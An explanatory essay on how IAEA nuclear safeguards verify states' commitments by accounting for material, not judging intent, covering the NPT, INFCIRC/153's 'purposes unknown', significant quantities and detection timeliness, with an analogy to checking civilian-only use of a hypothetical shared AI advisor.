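# Why nuclear safeguards count material instead of judging purposes, and whether questions to a shared AI advisor could be counted too

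## Nuclear safeguards and the problem of judging purpose

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to verify that states are keeping their commitments about nuclear material and facilities. Most of those commitments amount to a promise not to turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. This promise is hard to check because it concerns purpose. Power and weapons programmes use the same elements, the same kinds of plant and much of the same chemistry, and no instrument can detect what a government intends to do with its uranium. Inspectors therefore mostly check whether the material is still where it should be, and a state that can show them the material does not have to prove its intentions.

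### The materials

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to drive most reactors and a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low enriched, and uranium with 20 per cent or more as high enriched. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (Arab News) puts the level for a bomb at 90 per cent. The same machines that enrich uranium to reactor grade can enrich it further, and high enriched uranium is also used in research reactors and submarines.

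Plutonium hardly occurs in nature but is produced in reactors. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron, undergoes two radioactive decays and becomes plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, whether or not the operator wants plutonium. The spent fuel contains the plutonium along with highly radioactive fission products, the fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from these products. The separated plutonium can be blended with uranium to make mixed oxide fuel for reactors or used in a weapon.

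Safeguards sort nuclear material into two classes. Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or conversion into another element in a reactor. This class includes high enriched uranium, uranium-233 (which reactors make from thorium) and nearly all plutonium, even the plutonium in spent fuel, which takes more time and effort to use. Everything else is indirect-use material, which comprises natural, depleted and low enriched uranium, and thorium. The classification depends only on composition, so a kilogram of high enriched uranium is direct-use material whether it is in a university reactor or a bomb factory, and whatever its owner says it is for.

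### The treaty and the Agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into two groups. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties promise, under Article II, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV confirms every party's right to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A non-nuclear-weapon state may therefore own an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant and a store of plutonium and still comply with the treaty, as long as it does not use them to make weapons.

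Article III provides the check by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards. The Agency predates the treaty; its Statute took effect in 1957. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists 181 member states as of December 2025, a Board of Governors of 35 countries and a staff of about 2,500. The Agency acts under agreements with each state. Most are comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including material the state has not declared. The five nuclear-weapon states instead have voluntary agreements, under which they offer some civilian plants and the Agency chooses which to safeguard. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have agreements that cover only listed items.

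### The scale of the system

The Agency publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. The latest, published in June 2026, covers 2025. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *Publication of the IAEA's "Safeguards Statement for 2025"* (2026), breaks the results down by type of agreement. The Additional Protocol in the table is a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

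| Agreement | States | Finding for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of possible undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive only (Iran) | 1 | The same for facilities that escaped the attacks of June 2025; no conclusion for material at some of those hit |
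| Comprehensive only, with an old-style exemption for small holdings | 11 | No conclusion |
| Voluntary (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| Item-specific | 3 | The listed material and items remained in peaceful activities |

That makes 190 states, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements. The total leaves out North Korea, where the Agency does no verification, and Taiwan, which the Agency lists separately. Three NPT parties had no safeguards agreement. The number has since risen. *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, welcomed new comprehensive agreements for Somalia and Guinea. These probably account for the 192 states that the IAEA evaluator Madden (2026) gave in *Viewpoint* in July.

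The Agency has reached no conclusion about the eleven remaining states because it has not been able to check them, not because it suspects them. They have little or no nuclear material, and an early form of exemption, the original small quantities protocol, excuses them from sending the Agency an opening inventory and from admitting inspectors. There were fifteen such states a year earlier, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and the number falls as governments give up the original protocol.

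The findings rest on a lot of inspection and monitoring. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the Agency's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in service, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals verified. According to the IAEA's release on the previous year's Statement, inspectors visited over 1,300 places. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 calendar days on site, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

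Plutonium gives the clearest picture of the quantities of material involved, because governments publish figures for it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), counts about 430 tonnes of plutonium that is not directly available for weapons. About 165 tonnes of this is under international safeguards or monitoring, including all 47 tonnes that non-nuclear-weapon states own. Those 47 tonnes are thousands of times the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the Agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Coverage is thinner where the treaty does not require safeguards. The Panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the plutonium that governments declare as civilian at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, of which 232 tonnes lay outside safeguards. Various obligations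 prohibit military use of those 232 tonnes, but other countries have to take the owners' word that they are complying.

### What a state has, what it does and what it means to do

An inspector might try to verify any of three things about a state. One is what it physically has at a given place and date, such as the number of drums, the kilograms of material in each, and how enriched that material is. The inspector can weigh a drum and analyse a sample. A colleague from a rival country who repeats the measurement the following week should get the same answer, within the error of the instruments, whether or not the government being inspected is trusted.

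A state's actions are harder to check, since an action may be over before inspectors arrive. In an example from the glossary, an operator slips undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there long enough for plutonium to form, and takes it out again. The declared fuel is all present before and after, so counting it would show nothing wrong. But such actions leave traces. Somebody has to open a vessel, move a heavy object past a camera or break a seal, and particles of the material settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors reconstruct the event from these traces. This leaves more room for dispute than weighing material does, but the dispute is still about whether something happened.

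Inspectors cannot measure a state's intentions as they can its nuclear material. Intelligence services study documents, purchases and defectors' testimony for evidence of intent, but this evidence has to be interpreted, and governments that distrust one another will interpret it differently. There may also be no settled intention to discover. Ministers may disagree, or a cabinet may want the option of a bomb without having decided to build one, or it may decide the week after the inspectors leave. Judging intentions is also unfair to an innocent state, which can show where its uranium is but has no way to show that it will never want a weapon.

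The IAEA's working objectives concern what a state has and does. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency's glossary lists three: to detect diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Even "diversion" does not require inspectors to find a motive, because it covers removal for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The third objective is harder to meet by counting, because searching a whole country takes judgment about where to look and when to stop. This is why the table shows 63 states whose declared material the agency vouches for while it is still assessing whether they have undeclared material or activities.

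Iran shows how safeguards work when a state's purpose is disputed and inspectors lose access. The government has long insisted that its programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments hold that it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, 2025). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's 2015 agreement with foreign powers, by then defunct, had set a limit of 3.67 per cent. After the strikes, Iran refused the IAEA access to the damaged sites, and the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, meaning the unbroken record that seals, cameras and visits provide.

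Since then, the Agency has asked Iran for a special report on the location and condition of the material. Iran's safeguards agreement requires such a report after an event such as an attack. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, quoted the Director General, Rafael Grossi, as saying "Intentions are not enough"; inspectors on any visit would first check whether the Agency's seals were intact and whether anything was missing. By mid-September 2026, inspectors had done no field work in Iran for more than six months apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

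People have argued for more than twenty years over whether Iran wanted a bomb. Whether 440.9 kg of uranium is where it should be is a narrower question with a definite answer, which inspectors with access could at least try to find. Iran had declared this stock, but even a perfect account of it in May 2025 would not have explained why a country would enrich uranium to 60 per cent when its power station needs nothing of the kind. A state can move closer to a weapon while every gram of its material is accounted for. Accounting can show that material is missing, but not that a government has decided to take it. Safeguards rest on the assumption that detecting a loss will usually give enough warning, and the IAEA accordingly describes its objective as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection.

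### The shared advisor

Suppose several states share a superhuman advisor, an AI that answers questions better than any human expert, on condition that they ask it only civilian questions. No such arrangement exists, but if one did, somebody would have to check that the states kept to the rule, and that checker would face the nuclear inspector's problem of judging purpose. A question about keeping vaccines cold on bad roads is very nearly a question about supplying an army in the field, and the same answer would serve both. The checker could read each exchange and judge what it was for. Or there might be some quantity to count, as inspectors count plutonium, that would make this judgment unnecessary most of the time. Candidates include the chips the advisor runs on, the information in its answers, and three quantities that a data centre can log precisely, which are queries, tokens and compute.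 A query is one question put to the advisor, together with its answer. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a set of chips performs, or can perform, in a given period. It is much less clear that any of these three is related to misuse in the way that kilograms of plutonium are related to a bomb.

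## Why the agreements ask about missing material and not about intent

In 1946 the United States government asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected a plan in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants argued that peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so a nation with its own enrichment plants could turn them to weapons whenever it liked, and its neighbours would have only its good faith to rely on. They expected that rivals would suspect one another and that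 even skilled inspectors could not allay that suspicion.

Their remedy was to have an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, leaving nations only the safer work. If only the Authority could lawfully run a uranium mine, a mine run by anyone else would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever the ore was for. The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations that summer, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and governments went on to build their own plants. Later inspectors therefore had to check activities that were legal for states, and the existence of a plant was not evidence of a violation.

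### From military purpose to nuclear explosives

The IAEA began partly as a supplier and broker of nuclear goods, and its first safeguards were conditions of supply. Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, which governments agreed in 1956, the Agency must ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". The obligation covers equipment, services and information as well as uranium. It is also a broad test of how the assistance is used. On a literal reading, a supplied reactor that provided electricity to a naval dockyard would fail the test even if all its fuel stayed in the core. An inspector applying the test would therefore have to find out what the electricity was used for.

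The Agency kept this wording for a decade. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), a paper by a former head of Australia's safeguards office, traces the system's use of the word "diversion" to 1961, when the Agency defined it as using supplied items to further any military purpose or in breach of any other condition of the agreement. The Agency based its revised 1965 system on the same clause of the Statute.

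The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 narrowed the prohibition and greatly widened the coverage. Article III, which the IAEA reproduces in its agreement with Iran, concerns diversion from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Other military uses were no longer prohibited, so a state may withdraw uranium from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the Agency. But safeguards would now apply to all of a state's nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. Australian officials, in *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), called the new task "quite different" from the original concept and noted that some countries disagreed.

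The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970) records that the Agency's Board set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970, open to every member state, to turn the treaty article into an agreement that states could sign. Nearly 50 delegations took part, and the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. It produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (corrected reprint, 1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The comprehensive safeguards agreements now in force follow this template closely.

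### Four paragraphs of INFCIRC/153

Paragraph 2 gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to nuclear explosives. The purpose in that phrase is the Agency's, and it limits inspectors to verifying that material has not been diverted. They are not there to assess the country's defence policy or report on its industry. Taken alone, though, the paragraph poses a problem because it specifies where diverted material goes. To show that someone had diverted plutonium to a weapon, an inspector would apparently have to follow it there.

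Paragraph 28 gives safeguards two aims. One is the "timely" detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material, whether to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The other is to deter diversion, since anyone who tries it risks being found out early. The phrase "for purposes unknown" means that inspectors need not show what the material was diverted to. "Significant" means that they need not pursue every missing gram, and "timely" means that finding the loss after a bomb exists does not count. The committee put no figure on either word. Myron Kratzer, an American official who helped to negotiate the text, explained in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005) that the negotiators did not know what the numbers should be.

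Paragraph 29 sets out the method. Material accountancy, which means measuring nuclear material and keeping records of it, is the safeguards measure "of fundamental importance". Containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras, complement accountancy.

Paragraph 30 requires the Agency's technical conclusion to state how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. A material balance area is a bounded area in which everything entering, leaving and present can be measured. For example, a conclusion might report that 1.2 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant over a year, give or take 2 kg.

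Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, distinguish the safeguards objective in paragraph 2, which is the purpose of the whole agreement, from the technical objective in paragraph 28, which is what the procedures are supposed to detect. They find that before 1991 the Agency did not clearly separate the two, and inspectors worked to a practical version of paragraph 28, which was to detect in time if one significant quantity left a facility. The distinction helps explain why the agreement as a whole is concerned with bombs while the inspectors' daily task is to notice missing material.

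### What "purposes unknown" does

If the agreements defined diversion only as taking material for weapons, inspectors could find 10 kg of plutonium missing from a store, with the government refusing to say where it was, and still be unable to report a diversion. The Agency would first have to show that the plutonium was on its way into a weapon, and the government could correctly reply that nobody had shown this. Hiding the material better would therefore make a state safer from an adverse finding.

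With the phrase, inspectors can detect diversion by establishing that material is missing. The IAEA explained in a 1980 article in its *Bulletin* that the words are "very important for the practical application of safeguards" because the Agency does not have to attempt to determine how diverted material was used, including whether it went into explosives. Inspectors also don't have to find out who took the material, which the article says could be plant operators or other individuals as well as states.

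Kratzer seems to have been responsible for the wording. *For purposes unknown*, a June 2025 blog post by someone who calls Kratzer a colleague, recalls that he pushed for the phrase, got it, and enjoyed explaining why. The post does not repeat his explanation but gives the writer's own, which is that inspectors need only detect that material is not where it should be, without knowing where it went or what for. This account is second-hand and was written more than fifty years after the event, but it fits what Kratzer said about inspection in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion, that you go to where the materials are, see whether they are all there and try to measure their flow.

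Carlson treats the phrase as a rule about standards of proof. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, so an agreement that demanded irrefutable proof of one would be useless. But he adds a limit that the 1980 article does not mention. The Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has broken its agreement, cannot conclude that material was diverted just because its purpose is unknown. It needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and if the state offers a reasonable explanation, the Agency has to investigate it seriously.

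The difference would have mattered in Iran in June 2025. On 19 June, during Israeli attacks, Mohsen Rezaei, a senior general of the Revolutionary Guards, posted that Iran had moved all its enriched material to secure locations. *For purposes unknown* suggests that this sounds like diversion for purposes unknown. It proposes sending inspectors to the enrichment plant at Fordow to check whether the cylinders were gone, and reporting Iran to the Board if they were. By Carlson's standard, missing cylinders would raise the question of diversion without settling it. A government under bombardment has an obvious reason to move its uranium that has nothing to do with building a bomb.

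Carlson's reading is more careful, and it is sound when an adverse finding can take a state to the Security Council. Even so, it does not require inspectors to judge motives. If Iran moved the cylinders to protect them, it can say where they are, and inspectors can check. When the explanation for missing material is innocent, the material can nearly always be found, so a state can clear itself by producing it. The longer the state declines to do so, the weaker its explanation becomes.

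### What the negotiators wanted

Most of the surviving arguments for the design concern something other than intent. In 1971 five members of the committee, from West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, wrote short articles for the Agency's *Bulletin* about their work. They wrote about fairness, sovereignty, industrial secrets and cost. None of them mentioned "purposes unknown" or argued that a state's intentions are unknowable. It is reasonable to infer that they counted material because they despaired of judging intent, but they did not say so. Their articles do show that counting material suited governments with very different worries.

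Equal treatment was one of these. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, writing as West Germany's representative in Vienna, recalled that industrial states without nuclear weapons feared safeguards would hold back their peaceful nuclear industries as well. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, in an article printed beside Ungerer's, wanted procedures that were "objective, scientific and uniformly applied", and above all complete equality of treatment. A rule about kilograms can apply equally to every state, but an assessment of Japan's character would depend on who was making it.

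A uniform standard does not suit every state equally well. In 2005 Kratzer admitted he had toyed with letting the significant quantity vary from country to country, because a large power would hardly bother to acquire a single bomb. That is a fair point about strategy, but a varying quantity would depend on somebody's opinion of each state's intentions, and Kratzer himself thought the one-bomb standard could not be changed. The treaty also treated states unequally, since it does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Ungerer wrote that the fear of discrimination would disappear entirely only when their civilian material was inspected too. The United States and Britain had offered this, and Kratzer was convinced that the treaty would have failed without the American offer. He told the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory audience that, to the best of his knowledge,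 the Agency was by then inspecting no civilian nuclear activity in the United States.

Governments also wanted to know in advance how far inspectors would go. On paper, as Kratzer summarised it, the Statute let inspectors go anywhere at any time, see any data and even question people, so far as they needed to trace the material and check that a state was keeping its agreement. American officials would have been content with that, but most other governments were not. An inquiry into purpose would have needed the most alarming form of this access. Kratzer remembered half-serious discussions about whether the right of access to persons would let an inspector knock on a head of state's door and ask what was going on. INFCIRC/153 does not mention persons, although by Kratzer's account it does not stop inspectors from talking to them.

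Nuclear material, by contrast, is in a limited number of places. Wolf Häfele, a West German physicist who took part in separate talks with the Americans, proposed monitoring its flow and stocks at "strategic points", where it is easiest to measure, and the idea went into the treaty. Kratzer thought the Americans had lost nothing by this, since nobody inspects every room of a nuclear plant anyway. The committee then capped routine inspections, in man-days or man-years, for each of three classes of facility. The limits ranged from one inspection a year at a very modest plant, such as a research reactor, to continuous access at a commercial reprocessing plant. Paragraph 4 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* adds a general duty to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities.

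These limits were never meant to be absolute. Kratzer quoted the official record, in which the Japanese delegate described how inspections could expand. If the Agency found a discrepancy, it could inspect more thoroughly. If it was still not satisfied, it could add strategic points and, as a last resort, use its right of access at any time and in any place. Inspectors could therefore gain wider access because of a problem with the figures, without anyone first accusing the government of anything.

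West Germany particularly feared industrial espionage. Kratzer recalled that it expected nuclear power to become an important industry and worried that foreign inspectors would pass trade secrets to their own governments. Accounting reduced this risk, because an inspector who measures what enters and leaves a plant can learn a good deal about losses but little about the process. Imai described dividing the fuel cycle into blocks and leaving normal work and proprietary information inside each one undisturbed. The committee also limited the information that states must supply to the minimum necessary and required the Agency to keep commercial secrets. States that shared an AI advisor would have at least as much reason to keep a checker from reading their questions.

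By 2005 Kratzer had come to think that these fears had been grossly exaggerated from the start, and that they had hurt safeguards by creating constant pressure for less inspection. He may well have been right, but in 1970 the fears were strong enough that they could determine whether governments would sign.

The negotiators disagreed about who should do the checking. Kratzer recalled that Japan's delegation wanted the Agency only to confirm that each national accounting system was good. The Americans refused. Under the compromise, each state keeps the accounts. As the IAEA later put it, a national organisation lays the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible, and the Agency verifies the results independently. In his 1971 article, Kratzer insisted that a judgement of no diversion must ultimately rest on "objective evidence" and not on what the inspected party supplies.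 This comes close to requiring that inspectors check something measurable, and intentions can't be measured.

The safeguards had to be acceptable to governments that did not trust one another. Kratzer said the treaty would not have succeeded without West Germany, and Bonn and Moscow were still very hostile to each other. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed but were withholding ratification until they saw the safeguards. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had its own inspectors and wanted to keep the exclusive right to inspect its members. The Soviet Union would not accept Europeans inspecting Europeans with only nominal Agency safeguards. Under the compromise, Euratom would continue to inspect and the Agency could use its results, but the Agency had to reach its own conclusions. Both sides found this acceptable. Ungerer valued the guarantees against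 undue interference, and I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet member of the Agency's Board, wrote in the same series that the Agency could now do its job effectively while fully respecting states' sovereign rights. Neither government had to adopt the other's opinion of what West Germany might want in twenty years.

### What remains of purpose

Carlson shows that purpose still matters in the safeguards system, although paragraph 30 might suggest otherwise. In ordinary English, to divert something is to turn it to a different use. In safeguards, he argues, diversion means using material that is subject to a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. Nobody has to prove that the material physically moved. He thinks the reference to purpose lets the Agency judge an intended use from the available facts, without arguing over whether the forbidden use has already begun. On this view,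 a government that assigned a declared plutonium store to its weapons programme would be diverting the plutonium before anyone moved it, even though the material accounts would still balance.

The Agency's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* described diversion, under a comprehensive agreement, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. That description doesn't mention purpose, but Carlson says it was an illustration that readers mistook for a definition. If it were the definition, he adds, a state could escape the ban on weapons by never declaring the material.

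The narrow reading had caused trouble before. *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997) recalls that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had served as Agency inspectors said publicly that they could verify only what Iraq had declared. But paragraph 2 covers all nuclear material, and the conflict led to a detailed review of the negotiating history to establish what the drafters had meant. The review was completed in 1984, and the United States kept it classified until 1996. Kratzer called the shift from "all" to "declared" a mystery. One likely cause is that accountancy works on declared material, and people tend to mistake the part of a task they can measure for the whole task.

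Every agreement also addresses purpose by using the word "peaceful". A state with a comprehensive agreement undertakes that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use, except any it has openly withdrawn for a permitted military use such as submarine fuel. A missing drum is significant because the state has, in effect, already declared the purpose of everything it owns. If states could keep some plutonium for unstated reasons, an inspector who found a drum missing would learn very little.

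Inspectors also have to use some judgment. When the records and the measurements disagree, the 1980 IAEA article requires an investigation of the difference and then "a judgement as to its causes", which may be measurement error, an unmeasured loss or diversion. Looking for a cause is less contentious than looking for a motive, but inspectors can't tell a leaking pipe from a theft by the size of the difference alone.

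Under the Statute's original test, somebody had to prove that a use furthered a military purpose. The drafters removed that burden. Inspectors now have to show that material is missing under paragraph 28, and the state has to account for it. The law still forbids a purpose, and if the state's account fails, the Board may have to decide what the material was probably for.

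## Threshold quantities and detection times

Inspectors need numerical definitions of "significant" and "timely". How many drums they sample depends on how large a loss matters, and when they next visit depends on how soon they have to detect it. The IAEA settled on working figures in the late 1970s and still bases its inspection goals on them.

### How the words became numbers

The IAEA took its "threshold amounts", rough estimates of the material that one nuclear explosive requires, from an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the Agency, helped turn these into safeguards figures. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the group spent several years on the problem. It decided that four things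 needed numbers: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it gave the Agency its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

Accounts differ a little on who chose the quantities. Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, credits SAGSI. The IAEA's 1980 *Bulletin* article described them as values that its staff already used and SAGSI had confirmed "on a preliminary basis".

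In its 1983 booklet *Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, the Agency explained that policy had to enter into the choice of figures, since they could not be deduced from physical or technical axioms. It added that losing one significant quantity (SQ) might have grave political consequences in one country and much smaller ones in another. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), advised the United States Congress that every safeguards system contains some subjectivity of this kind. However small a diversion inspectors can detect in a given period, a state can try to take the same amount more slowly, although slowing the diversion is still useful.

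Setting these numbers took judgment, but experts exercised it in advance and for all countries together. Anyone setting a compute threshold for an AI advisor would have to make a similar choice, with less physics to base it on.

### The significant quantities

The current values, from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, are the same as those of 1980.

| Material | One SQ | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
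| Plutonium | 8 kg | All the plutonium, unless 80 per cent or more is plutonium-238 |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg | The uranium-235 it contains |
| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg | The uranium-235 it contains (about 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All the thorium |

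The uranium thresholds refer to uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium in one SQ depends on its enrichment. For reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, one SQ is 75 kg divided by 0.04, or 1,875 kg of uranium, roughly the amount in four fuel assemblies for a common type of power reactor. The uranium-235 threshold is three times as high for low enriched uranium as for high enriched uranium, presumably in part because a state would still have to enrich the material, and enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 behind in the waste.

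An SQ is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, though people often confuse the two. A state unavoidably loses some material when converting it to metal and manufacturing components, so it has to divert more than it will end up with. The Agency includes these losses in the SQ because its inspectors look for material that has left storage. The official definition gives only an approximate amount, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common mistake of treating the SQ as the minimum needed for a bomb.

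The threshold amounts and the significant quantities (SQs) for direct-use material have the same weights but apply to different compositions. The threshold amounts were estimates for nearly pure material, such as uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent. The SQs cover uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more and almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes. This simplifies inspectors' work because they can count a kilogram of plutonium from a power reactor's spent fuel the same as a kilogram made for weapons.

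The SQ also does not permit a state to lose smaller amounts. When inspectors count fuel at a typical research reactor, they aim to notice a single missing assembly, which normally holds no more than 400 grams of high enriched uranium, according to the 1983 booklet. At a few plants that handled large amounts of low enriched uranium, measurement error had forced the Agency to set less strict detection goals, of up to five SQs.

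### Conversion times and timeliness goals

To quantify "timely", SAGSI used the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The group recommended that the time allowed for detection be of the same order of magnitude. The table pairs the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from the previous edition.

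| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds, in unused mixed oxide fuel, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel, meaning fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

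Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium about every month, but fresh power-reactor fuel only once a year. The interval for spent fuel is between the two because a state would first have to extract the plutonium.

The goals only loosely match the conversion times. The one-month goal is three or four times as long as a state would need to convert metal. Cochran finds this puzzling, but the 1983 booklet probably explains it. The Agency took "the same order of magnitude" to mean a factor of one to three, and three times ten days is a month. The goal still seems to have loosened since 1983, when the Agency was aiming for two to three weeks for plutonium and high enriched uranium. The match is loose for low enriched uranium too. SAGSI first put its conversion time at about a year, but the Agency now gives three to twelve months, so a one-year goal fits only the slow end of the range.

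Plant operations also limit how short the goals can be. To take a complete inventory of a plutonium plant, the operator usually has to stop the process and clean out the equipment, which often takes more than seven to ten days. A plant that did this as often as the conversion time suggests would have little or no time to produce anything. The Agency therefore required at least one full inventory a year and relied on partial inventories, seals, cameras and sometimes resident inspectors in between.

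### What the figures assume about a state

The conversion times assume an imaginary state that lacks only the nuclear material for a weapon. It has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes, and has made and tested the non-nuclear parts. The times don't include moving the material to the workshop or assembling the weapon. Few non-nuclear-weapon states, if any, are likely to fit this description. A state that still had to build a conversion plant would need far longer than the times in the table.

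The Agency nevertheless applied the description to every state. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up its Safeguards Criteria, which set the frequency and intensity of inspection for each type of facility. These assume that the capability to convert diverted material "cannot be ruled out, regardless of State-specific factors". A country with little nuclear industry therefore gets the same conversion time as a country with a large one, and inspectors don't have to judge whether either has a secret workshop. The Agency later allowed longer goals for states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material, so a finding about the country as a whole can now relax the timetable.

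The figures rest on a similar assumption about intent. The earlier glossary, as Cochran quotes it, assumed that a diversion would be part of a plan to make at least one weapon with as little risk of discovery as possible. Safeguards planners thus attribute the same hostile plan to every state, so they never have to estimate what a particular government wants. As a result, innocent states put up with inspections timed for a weapons programme they do not have.

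The quantities rest on a more relaxed assumption. They concern a state's first weapon, and the Agency set aside the more sophisticated methods of the nuclear-weapon states as special cases. Together, the quantities and detection times imply a government that has secretly finished the rest of its weapons programme but has not learned to use less material. Each assumption can be defended separately, but the two are hard to reconcile.

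### The dispute over the quantities

In August 1994, after German police seized smuggled nuclear material that apparently came from Russia, Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General. They asked for an eightfold cut in the SQs for direct-use material, to 1 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) sets out their case and reprints the replies.

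They argued that the official values were too high even for a country's first and simplest weapon. They said the Agency should assume a capable opponent, because the relevant technical knowledge had spread and safeguards applied to many countries with advanced nuclear industries. They also objected to raising the threshold to allow for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover much of the lost material. They wanted the threshold to be well below the amount needed for one weapon, since a state might take a little from each of several places.

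The IAEA had already considered that last possibility in 1983. It thought the scheme unattractive because many plants and their staff would have to co-operate, and it believed governments would not accept the inspections needed to rule it out. The point about acceptance is strong, but the one about co-operation is weaker because a government can order the plants it owns to take part.

Bruno Pellaud, the head of the Agency's safeguards department, replied on Blix's behalf in September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that the Agency had repeatedly reviewed the values, taking into account the mass and isotopic composition of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. Each time it had found insufficient reason to change them. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion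 of any size, including one below 8 kg.

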